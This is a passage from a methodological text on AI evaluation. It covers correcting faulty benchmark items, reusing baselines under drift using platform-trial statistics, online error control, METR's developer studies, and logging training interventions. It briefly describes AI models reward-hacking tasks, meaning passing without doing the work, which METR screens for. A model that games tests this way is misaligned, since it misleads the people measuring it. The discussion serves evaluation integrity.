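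But this signal misses many faults. An earlier expert review had corrected the answer keys for 85 of the questions, and the models had unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them. A team that relied on unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

A looser rule flags more questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) counted how many of twelve models solved each of 3,076 medical questions. Among the questions that all twelve missed, they flagged and then inspected those where at least eight models gave the same answer. This rule would still miss a faulty key if even one model matched it.

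When a multiple-choice answer key is wrong, a model can pass only by choosing the same wrong answer, and it is unlikely that every model will. A coding test that checks too little lets every model pass. Inspecting passing answers therefore matters more for coding tasks than for multiple-choice questions.

A team can also read every test item, regardless of the models' results. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician went through all of them twice. The researchers edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading, but deleted none, so anyone can still calculate the original score.

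One tagged problem asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in any problem at a certain 2023 contest. Nobody could solve it without the question sheets, but GPT-5 gave the recorded answer and passed. A review of only the model's failures would have missed this problem.

But the mathematician had not checked the reference answers. When Ballon and colleagues later examined 100 cases in which two AI graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers, they found errors in another 14 problems. A team with the resources should both read every item and examine cases where graders disagree, because the two methods reveal different faults.

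### Two large corrections

A team that fixes only the faults it happens to notice can miss many others. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. A systematic review later found errors in 42%.

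Some of the earlier corrections came from testing a particular model. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the evaluation of GPT-5.2 Pro revealed faults in two problems. Epoch fixed them and gave credit to five models or settings, not just the one it was testing. That was the right way to apply a correction, but faults found this way tend to be those that lowered the tested model's score.

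Epoch AI's systematic review covered all four difficulty tiers. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026, and Epoch then began a thorough human review. Covering every tier avoids the worst selection bias, but an AI reviewer may still be better at finding errors in problems it can solve. If so, the corrections would favour models with similar strengths.

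Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Tier 4, the hardest level, lost 7 of its 50 problems, while the other tiers lost 5 of 300. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose and the ranking stayed similar. When the new version launched in June, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch kept the first version available, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists no further revision.

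Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, needed even more repair. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside experts judged each question and answer. The team also ran several leading models eight times on each question and compared their answers with the answer key. Reviewers then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged.

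Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable. Each correction had to preserve what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still in the set, each labeled with the reason its validity is uncertain and the expertise that could settle it. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Gain |
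|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 points |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 points |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 points |

The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the models in the same order, though some gaps between them changed. DeepSeek V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Qwen3-Max on the original questions and 1.8 points behind on the corrected ones. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the table gives no sign that the corrections favoured Qwen3-Max, whose score rose slightly less than average.

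Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on questions whose text or answer had changed. The size of this gain partly reflects how the reviewers found the faults. Disagreement between the models and the answer key helped draw attention to a question, so the original scores on the revised questions were bound to be low. Reviewers were less likely to notice a wrong answer that the models happened to match, and correcting it would have lowered the models' scores.

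Corrections can change rankings more than they did here. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tasks that involve turning questions into database queries, where correcting the questions and reference queries could change the ranking of methods.

### Adding tasks: METR's Time Horizon 1.1

The evaluation organisation METR removed, corrected and added test items at the same time. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, then fits a curve that relates length to the model's chance of success.

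METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a revision of its task suite that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed or updated tasks were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to *reward-hack*, meaning that a model could get the points without doing the work. METR therefore corrected faults that had helped models as well as faults that had hurt them. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, were left unchanged.

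METR added tasks because its old suite had only 14 that take a person eight hours or more, too few to measure the strongest models well. The new suite has 31. With it, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had attempted only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the others are estimates.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed large changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend in time horizons. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old suite to 131 days with the new one, which raised yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

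The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. Estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to calculate it.

Random variation in which tasks were chosen does not readily explain the change. The new doubling time is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and that these two suites overlap substantially. The result should therefore vary less between them. The two trends are also based on slightly different sets of models.

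METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It calls this a natural consequence of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria", and considers the better suite worth a small change in the quantity it estimates. The difference between 165 days and 131 comes from the change of test and is not evidence that AI progress sped up in January 2026.

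METR also replaced its harness, moving from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To find out how much this mattered, it ran some models in both. Three of them took both suites in both harnesses, with these time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
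| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The harness made almost no difference on the new tasks, but on the old ones GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited those models. METR concludes that the harness explains a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates, and that most of the change comes from the tasks and from chance variation between runs.

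METR tested the old and new tasks both with and without the move to Inspect, and the effects of the two changes do not simply add up. With the move, o3's time horizon fell by 16 minutes on the old tasks and rose by 3 minutes on the new ones, though the intervals around all these figures are wide. METR did not separate the effects of adding, removing and updating tasks in the same way, so its comparison does not show how much of the steeper trend comes from fixing faults and how much from a different mix of tasks. It has published the data for both versions, and an analyst trying to separate these effects could start with the 102 unchanged tasks.

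METR still lists 1.1 as the current suite on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements. It corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

### A procedure for revising a test set

The sample protocol for the two post-training recipes tells reviewers to settle doubts about questions before the final scoring. If someone finds a fault after scoring, the team can no longer do that, but it can still keep the results from deciding which items go:

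1. The team inspects every item if it can. Otherwise, it inspects the items that any of the models failed, plus a random sample of those that all of them passed.
2. It writes down what counts as a fault. Reviewers then receive the items in random order, without the models' answers or the reason why each item is on the list.
3. It applies each decision to every model.
4. It reports the scores on both versions and the effect of each class of change.
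5. It gives the revised set a new version number and keeps the old set available.

Sampling makes it practical to inspect passes. If reviewers find no fault in 100 randomly chosen passes, the team can be 95% sure that fewer than 3% of all passes are faulty. If they find several faulty ones, the team needs to read the rest.

Reviewers sometimes need to look at the models' attempts, because a loophole may be obvious only once a model has used it. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own judgement from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the models' attempts. METR routinely looks for undeserved passes. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible reward hacks, and several people then review the flagged runs. It also checks whether a model had enough tokens to finish, because running out could cause an undeserved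 failure.

How much the team must redo depends on what it changed. If it corrects only an answer key, it can rescore the saved answers, but if it changes a question's wording, every model has to answer again because the saved answers were to a different question. Thirteen of METR's 53 updates changed only the estimate of how long a person needs for a task, so those updates did not require the models to attempt the tasks again.

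Corrected questions also need checking, because corrections can introduce new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models rewrote badly written questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated check found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. The same review notes that filtering out badly written questions changed model rankings more than removing questions at random. This does not prove that the flaws caused the difference, since the filtered questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty. Comparing each repaired question with its original would give stronger evidence.

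Suppose the team comparing two recipes corrects 40 answer keys, removes 25 questions that nobody could answer, and adds 65 new ones. It could report the changes like this:

| Version of the test | Questions | Standard recipe | New recipe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, as originally scored | 1,000 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 2.5 points |
| With 40 keys corrected | 1,000 | 62.0% | 64.6% | 2.6 points |
| With 25 questions also removed | 975 | 63.4% | 65.9% | 2.6 points |
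| 1.1, with 65 questions also added | 1,040 | 62.3% | 65.6% | 3.3 points |

The new recipe's lead passes the threshold of about 2.8 points only in version 1.1, and the increase comes almost entirely from the added questions. A reader who saw only the final row might attribute the increase to the corrections. The team also has to state which version decides the comparison. Under the sample protocol, version 1.0 remains the planned test and the other rows are exploratory.

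A version number should cover everything that affects the score, including the grader and the tests. Epoch AI has said it plans to tie each benchmark run to the exact revision of its code, which would let others see what a model was tested on.

### Faulty items in safety tests

A broken item usually lowers a model's score on a capability test but often raises it on a safety test. If a harmful request is so garbled that nobody could act on it, the model will refuse or reply with something harmless, and the developer will count a pass. Nobody looks into these passes, but people are tempted to dispute every failure by arguing that the request was unrealistic or ambiguous.

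Suppose a third of the 300 harmful requests in the sample protocol are faulty. The developer checks only the requests that the model complied with, drops the faulty ones, and declares the model safe if no failures remain. Each removal may be justified, but only 200 of the requests could count against the model. A model exactly at the 1% limit would pass about 13% of the time, instead of 5%. Reviewing all 300 requests would have revealed the shortage, and the developer could have written 100 more before scoring the model.

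OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A developer who removes a request from a test should therefore show outside reviewers both the request and the model's reply. A badly worded request is a poor basis for a failure rate, but if the model answered it with working instructions for an attack, the developer still needs to fix that behavior.

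## Adding new models and reusing old baseline results

Six months after comparing two training recipes, a team might want to try a third. It could save money by reusing its old score for the standard recipe instead of testing that model again. But if the testing conditions have changed since then, the gap between that score and the third recipe's score includes the effect of the change.

The organisers of a platform trial face the same choice whenever a new drug enters. *Concurrent controls* are patients who join the control group while the trial is also assigning patients to the new drug, so chance alone decides which treatment each patient gets. *Non-concurrent controls* joined before the new drug entered. The trial already has their data, but these patients may have been sicker than later ones or had worse general care.

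### How a change in conditions looks like progress

Suppose a harness update adds 3 points to every model's score, perhaps because the old version cut off long answers. The baseline scored 60% before the update. A new model that is exactly as good will now score about 63%. If the team compares the two scores with a one-sided 2.5% test, it will often declare the new model better:

| Questions behind the two scores | Standard error of the gap | Chance that an equally good model passes |
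|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 1,000 | 2.2 points | 28% |
| The same 1,000 for both models | 1.4 points | 56% |
| Separate sets of 4,000 | 1.1 points | 79% |

A more precise comparison makes the mistake more likely, because it detects the 3-point difference more reliably. The scores do differ, but the harness caused the difference.

Statisticians call such a change in conditions *drift* or a *time trend*. In AI work, conditions can also drift when the team changes nothing. A provider may update a model but keep its name, a website that agents use in a test may get a new layout, or human graders may become stricter.

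### What simulations of drug trials found

*Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* (Lee and Wason, 2020) simulated a trial with 550 patients on a first drug and 550 controls. A second drug entered after 25%, 50% or 75% of the controls had joined. Patients' outcomes improved over time by 2% to 8% of a standard deviation, equally in every arm. The 3-point harness effect would be about 6% of a standard deviation.

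The bias was largest when outcomes improved by 8% in a sudden step and the drug entered last. In that case, using all the controls overstated the drug's effect by 0.06 standard deviations, in a trial designed to detect an effect of 0.15. With 550 patients on the new drug, a simple 5% test would give a false positive about 26% of the time. Using only concurrent controls removed the bias.

But using only the concurrent controls also greatly reduces power. Without drift, a simple test in this late-entry case has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect if it uses all the controls, compared with about 47% if it uses only the concurrent ones, so people keep looking for ways to include the older data.

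Lee and Wason found that including older controls without adjustment distorted the error rate unless the drift was below about 0.5% of a standard deviation. For a model with an accuracy near 60%, that is a quarter of a percentage point, and few AI teams could rule out a change that small. Lee and Wason recommend planning confirmatory trials on the assumption that only concurrent controls will count. For exploratory work, they found that including older controls can reduce the typical error of an estimate if the drift is small.

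A team can check for drift before reusing old baseline results, but a small check will usually miss it. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2023) describes this "test-then-pool" approach, in which researchers combine old and new controls unless a test finds a difference between them. If the team reran its baseline on 200 new questions and compared the result with the old score, a two-sided 5% test would detect the 3-point harness effect only about 13% of the time.

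FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a revised draft, recommends that the main comparison use only control patients who could have received the new drug. This also excludes some concurrent controls, such as patients whose kidney disease made the drug unsafe. Similarly, if a new model cannot process images, the team should leave image questions out of the baseline's score as well.

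The FDA allows exceptions in rare circumstances, for example when a disease is so uncommon that a trial cannot recruit enough controls. The company has to agree on the exception with the agency before the trial starts. Otherwise, it could include the older controls only if they made its drug look good.

### Correcting an old score for drift

If another arm was in the trial both before and after the new drug entered, its results show how much outcomes drifted. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyse a correction that treats drift as a single step between two periods. Let C₁ and C₂ be the control group's average outcomes before and after the new drug enters, and A₁ and A₂ the averages for a drug that was there throughout. The estimate of what the control group would achieve in the second period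 is

(1 − ϱ)C₂ + ϱ[C₁ + (A₂ − A₁)].

The first part uses the concurrent controls. The second takes the older controls and adds the change seen in the other drug's patients. The weight ϱ depends on the group sizes. If all four groups are equally large, ϱ is 0.25, and the estimate has 25% less variance than one from concurrent controls alone. If the control group and the other drug always get equal numbers of patients, the reduction is at most 50%, however many older controls there are.

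The correction works even if the drift within a period is gradual, provided that the organisers assign patients in balanced blocks. Assuming a steady drift is riskier. When Lee and Wason adjusted for a straight-line trend but the true change was a sudden step, up to half of the bias remained in the version that used every arm. Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, tried flexible curves in simulated trials with ten drugs. The curves worked for smooth drift but gave too many false positives after sudden jumps, which are the kind of change a harness update causes. An AI team should therefore start a new period at each known change in conditions instead of fitting a curve over time.

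All these corrections assume that drift affects every arm equally. In one of the 2022 simulations, the control group's average rose by 0.1 standard deviations between periods. When the other drug's average rose by less, a test designed to give false positives 2.5% of the time could give them more than 5% of the time. When it rose by more, the false positive rate fell below 1%, and the test missed more real effects. In a setting with yes-or-no outcomes, the false positive rate went above 10%.

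Krotka and colleagues relaxed the assumption by letting each drug drift somewhat differently. This reduced the excess false positives but did not eliminate them. A model that puts no limit on how differently the drugs drift protects the error rate, but Bofill Roig and colleagues show that the older controls then contribute nothing to the estimated effect.

It is doubtful that drift affects all AI models equally. METR's change of harness, for example, lowered o3's time horizon on the old tasks but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Even a change that helps all models cannot add 3 points to one that already scores 99%. If an update multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by the same amount, and one model rises from 60% to 63%, a model at 90% would rise to only 91.1%.

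### Rerunning baselines and using anchor models

The best solution is to rerun the old baseline alongside the new model, on the same questions and with the same harness. For the team's 1,000 questions, this means generating another 1,000 answers, but the team doesn't have to assume anything about drift. The team should keep the baseline's weights, prompts and settings so that it can rerun it later.

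If there are too many old models to rerun, the team can rerun a few of them, known as *anchor models*, and use the changes in their scores to correct the rest. It can do the same when a provider has withdrawn the baseline. The formula above then loses its first part, because there are no concurrent results, and the corrected score is the old one plus the average change in the anchors. Suppose the results look like this:

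| Model | Old harness | New harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn baseline | 60% | Not available | Unknown |
| Anchor 1 | 55% | 58.5% | +3.5 points |
| Anchor 2 | 58% | 60.5% | +2.5 points |
| Anchor 3 | 64% | 67% | +3 points |
| New model | Not available | 64% | Unknown |

The anchors gained 3 points on average, so the baseline would probably score about 63% today, which shrinks the new model's lead from 4 points to 1. If every score comes from a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of that lead is about 3.1 points with one anchor and 2.5 with three. It would be 2.2 if the team could rerun the baseline. Giving each anchor the same questions under both harnesses would reduce the noise.

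These standard errors don't account for the possibility that the update affected the baseline and the anchors differently. If it added 3 points to the baseline but only 1 to the anchors, the correction would leave the new model with a false advantage of 2 points. The anchors should therefore resemble the baseline in accuracy and in how they use tools, and the team should report each anchor's change as well as the average. If those changes vary widely, the correction is unreliable.

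In *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, Viele (2026), a statistician who designs such trials, considers it more plausible that differences between arms stay constant than that outcomes do, though this isn't guaranteed. Viele also stresses that these methods supplement concurrent controls and don't replace them. If a model has been withdrawn, its old results have to replace a concurrent control, so the result should be treated as exploratory. If no anchor ran under both sets of conditions, the team can't separate the model's advantage from drift, and should report the old score with its date and harness without testing the difference.

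A team can prepare for model withdrawals by including at least one open-weight model among its anchors, since a provider cannot withdraw a copy the team has stored. Before switching to a new harness, the team can also run every available model in both the old and new harnesses. If only the grader has changed, the team can regrade a withdrawn model's saved answers.

If the new recipe wins, the team may also want to make it the baseline for the next comparison. Lee, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials*, warn that replacing a trial's control treatment can make the earlier controls redundant and may also change the research question. An AI team has a further reason to rerun the winner, because its old score is probably too high (the winner's curse) and would make the next model look worse than it is.

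### Should each model have its own error rate?

A team that keeps testing new models will eventually get a false positive, even if it runs a fresh baseline every time. BB-EDGE corrects for every pair on a fixed list of models, but a continuing programme has no final list. Statisticians disagree about whether the organisers of a platform trial should control the error rate for each drug separately or for the whole platform.

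The argument for treating drugs separately is that they answer separate questions. If two companies test unrelated drugs in two trials, neither company has to meet a stricter standard because of the other. The FDA sees no general reason to change this when the drugs share a trial, because the expected number of false positives is the same. STAMPEDE, the prostate cancer trial, has followed this approach by using the same error rate for added treatments as for the original ones.

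*Principles of Conditionality and Layering of Error Rates* (Cui, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) also defends separate error rates. If every study keeps its own rate at 5%, regulators can expect to approve about five of every 100 ineffective drugs, whether or not the studies share data. Controlling only the total would invite abuse, because a company allowed a 20% total across four drugs could include three worthless compounds, test each at 1%, and test the drug it wants to sell at 17%.

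The case for platform-wide control is strongest when one decision depends on all the comparisons. If a team tries ten versions of a recipe and announces an improvement, one false positive is enough to make the announcement wrong. FDA makes a similar exception for several doses or formulations of one drug, which it regards as closely related questions. So a team should correct for all the variants of its own recipe, but a developer who submits an unrelated model to a public benchmark should not face a higher threshold because others submitted models earlier.

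Sharing a baseline complicates both positions. Suppose ten new models are all exactly as good as the baseline, and the team tests each at 2.5%, with equally large, separate sets of questions for all the models:

| False positives among ten tests | A separate baseline for each model | One shared baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one | 22% | 14% |
| Chance of two or more | 2.5% | 5.5% |

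Sharing a baseline lowers the chance of getting any false positives but raises the chance of getting several at once. If the baseline scores 1.5 standard errors too low, each new model's chance of a false positive rises from 2.5% to 10%. Cui and colleagues calculate that when ten ineffective drugs are tested at the 5% level, sharing a control group leaves the average number of false positives at 0.5 but raises the standard deviation from 0.69 to 1.16.

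A control group that does well by chance can also hide real benefits. None of the first four drugs in the HEALEY trial for the nerve disease ALS improved the main outcome. Cui and colleagues say the drugs may not have worked, the shared control group may have done unusually well, or both.

Measuring the baseline more precisely reduces this risk. The FDA suggests assigning more patients to a shared control group than to each drug, for example √3 times as many when there are three drugs. By the same rule, a team with ten new models would test the baseline on √10, or about 3.2, times as many questions as each new model. The team should also not count ten wins over one baseline run as ten independent successes.

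### An error budget for models that keep arriving

A team can control errors across the whole platform without knowing how many models will arrive. It can use an *online* procedure, which sets each test's significance level from earlier decisions alone. As with an agent that keeps updating itself, the team can divide one error budget into shares that never add up to more than the total. When a test declares a win, the team can also pass that test's share on to the next one. If the win is real, the test could not have produced a false positive, so its share is unused. If the win is false, the family already contains an error, and further errors cannot raise the chance of having at least one.

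Suppose the total budget is 2.5%, the first model gets half of it, and each later model gets half as much as the one before. The models take the same 1,000 questions as the baseline, with a standard error of 1.4 points for each gap. Only the second model wins:

| Model | Initial share | Level used | Lead needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.25% | 1.25% | 3.2 points | No win |
| Second | 0.63% | 0.63% | 3.5 points | Wins |
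| Third | 0.31% | 0.94% | 3.3 points | No win |
| Fourth | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.2 points | No win |

Without the second model's win, the third would have needed a lead of 3.9 points. Testing each model separately at 2.5% would require a lead of 2.8 points for each. The difference grows as the budget runs down, and a tenth model would need a lead of 5.7 points after nine failures. If the shares declined more slowly, later models would get more of the budget and early ones would get less.

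In *Online error control for platform trials*, Robertson (2022) found in simulations that online methods can have a much lower family-wise error rate than uncorrected tests, and noticeably more power than dividing the error rate equally among all the tests. Some methods need care when arms share a control group. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) reports a simulated platform trial in which every procedure except Adaptive-Spending kept the rate at 5%. Adaptive-Spending exceeded it moderately when fewer than 60% of the treatments worked. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) extends the approach to trials with interim analyses, updating the allocations after each formal decision.

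*A multi-arm multi-stage platform design that allows pre-planned addition of arms* (Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a trial that adds arms at planned times needs fewer patients than separate trials would, even when it controls the error rate across the whole platform. Methods based on conditional errors can allow unplanned arms to be added, but Lee and colleagues note that this can make the tests too strict when many arms join.

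When there are many tests, a team might instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of declared wins that are false. Online versions reduce the allowance for error after each failure and increase it after each win. Cui and colleagues object that companies could manipulate this rate. For example, a developer could enter 19 models that are certain to win, so that one false win would make up only 5% of its 20 wins. The method is more suitable for deciding which ideas deserve another test than for certifying a particular model.

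### METR's second developer experiment

Both the conditions and the participants changed during METR's study of how AI affects programmers' work. Its first experiment, from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026.

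The second experiment had 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Developers submitted a description of each task before starting it, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. Developers then recorded how long the task took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first experiment.

METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

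In each experiment, the tasks done without AI are concurrent controls for the AI tasks, so a general change in working conditions should affect both kinds of task. But the change from a 19% increase to an 18% reduction should not be credited entirely to better AI, because the two experiments measured the effect on different groups of tasks and people. The earlier figure covers all the original developers, while the later one covers only those who agreed to return for a third of the pay. More developers than before also said they would not want to do half their work without AI.

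In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part also said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Developers held these tasks back before METR randomly assigned the others, so this did not bias the comparison between submitted tasks. But the result describes only the submitted tasks, and the missing ones were probably those where AI would have helped most.

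Other losses happened after the random assignment, and these do bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to that condition. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and take an hour with or without AI, while the others are hard and take two hours with AI and four without. AI then cuts the average time by 40%, from 2.5 hours to 1.5. If developers withheld every hard task, the experiment would correctly find no effect on the easy ones. But if they submitted all the tasks and abandoned some of the hard ones when they could not use AI, the results would look like this:

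| Hard tasks finished without AI | Average with AI | Average without AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 40% less time |
| Half | 1.5 hours | 2.0 hours | 25% less time |
| None | 1.5 hours | 1.0 hour | 50% more time |

In the last row, AI appears to slow developers down, even though it slows none of the tasks. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer alike. Analysing every assigned task would avoid the problem, but the researchers would need to know how long the unfinished ones would have taken.

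METR considered the unfinished tasks a less severe problem than the missing developers and tasks. It also found that some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their time hard to measure, and that the quality of finished work sometimes differed between conditions. It concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much.

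A reanalysis of the published data somewhat supports the idea that the missing tasks mattered. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speedup overall. The estimate was 12% for tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, partly because it gave a larger difference. TFD also estimated a 20% speedup by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that benefited most. That figure illustrates how much selection could matter, but no analysis of the submitted tasks can measure the speedup on the missing ones.

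METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to take part and finish their tasks. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would reduce selection among tasks, but it would deter more of the developers who dislike working without AI and have less power to detect an effect.

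## Recording interventions and judging what the evidence still supports

METR could explain why its second developer experiment was hard to interpret because it knew how many developers had returned, what it had paid them and which tasks they had left unfinished. Training logs seldom record a team's decisions in that much detail. A log may show that the learning rate halved at step 2,500, but not that an engineer halved it because the new recipe was performing worse. Without a record of the reason, nobody can tell afterwards whether the change was blinded.

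### What to write down

For each intervention, a team should record the time, the change, who decided on it, what they had seen, their reason, the alternatives they considered, and the state of the run before and after. Suppose that around step 3,100 the loss in the new recipe's run rises by 12%, less than the 20% that triggers the sample protocol's rule for unstable training. The engineers look for a cause and find a damaged data file that both recipes use. Their entry might look like this:

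| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 15:40, with both runs at step 3,120 |
| Change | Leave out data file 412 in both runs |
| Who decided | Two engineers on the training team |
| What they had seen | The loss in both runs (up 12% for the new recipe and 3% for the standard one), but no scores |
| Reason | About 900 answers in the file are garbled |
| Alternatives | Change nothing; leave the file out of the new recipe's run only; start both runs again |
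| State before | Checkpoints from step 3,000; data list version 7 |
| State after | Both runs restarted from step 3,000 at 17:05; data list version 8 |
| Status | Unplanned, so the comparison is now exploratory |

These engineers had seen no scores, but they knew the file was hurting the new recipe more, so the change was not blinded. Leaving the file out of both runs was fairer than leaving it out of one, though removing it probably still helps the new recipe more. Because the team kept the old checkpoints and data list, it can measure that advantage later by training two more branches with the file included.

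The engineers should write the entry before they restart training. Once they know whether the change worked, they may remember their reasons differently.

### What software can record

Software can fill in much of such an entry. Interactive Training 2, which Zhang and colleagues released in July 2026, is a system for steering live training runs. The training program first lists which settings people may change and which actions they may request. Requests from people, scripts and AI agents all join the same queue, each with its type, details, source, identifier and time. The program carries out each request at the next control point, where the training loop can safely be changed, and records whether it succeeded.

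In one example, an AI agent asks the program to save a checkpoint at 6:01:46. Two seconds later, the journal records a checkpoint at step 200 with a loss of 0.2709. The journal also keeps failed requests, so readers can see what someone tried to do as well as what happened. Zhang and colleagues likewise plot every round of training, including rounds that did worse than earlier ones.

The system cannot show whether the agent's decisions were good. The agent took 1,207 successful actions across 47 rounds, but Zhang and colleagues caution that this count does not measure how good its decisions were. Their published journals also omit step-by-step measurements, which limits how far an outsider can reconstruct what the agent saw.

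Informal looks at results are a bigger gap. Zhang and colleagues list each call to the AI agent as an event, but not a person looking at the charts. An engineer could watch the scores all evening, discuss them with colleagues and decide to leave the run alone, and the journal would record none of it. That decision may have depended on the results as much as a decision to change the run would.

People therefore have to log for themselves each time they look at results early. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) does this for two related experiments, one of which finished first. It lists three times someone read the finished experiment's results before the other was complete, with the approximate time, who read them, and how many of the other experiment's 20 pairs of runs were done (1, 5 and 10). Nobody read the unfinished experiment's results, and it ran to its planned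 size. Readers can use this record to judge whether the early looks are likely to have mattered.

### What to disclose

Few readers will read a full journal, so a team has to select what readers need. Clinical researchers have a standard for this, which extends the CONSORT reporting guideline to trials with adaptive designs. In *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues (2020) ask researchers to separate planned changes from unplanned ones. For each important unplanned change, researchers should give the reason and state whether anyone had already seen interim results by treatment group. They should also state who had access to those results, which planned rules they followed or overruled, and who made those decisions.

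Many researchers leave such details out. In one review that Dimairo and colleagues cite, the reports of 151 of 251 adaptive trials did not explain how the researchers had limited bias from interim analyses. A short disclosure can cover what changed, when, at whose request and what people knew at the time. For example, the DAWN researchers, who tested clot removal after a stroke, reported that they had promoted a secondary outcome to a joint primary one 30 months after the start, at the FDA's request, while the trial was still blinded.

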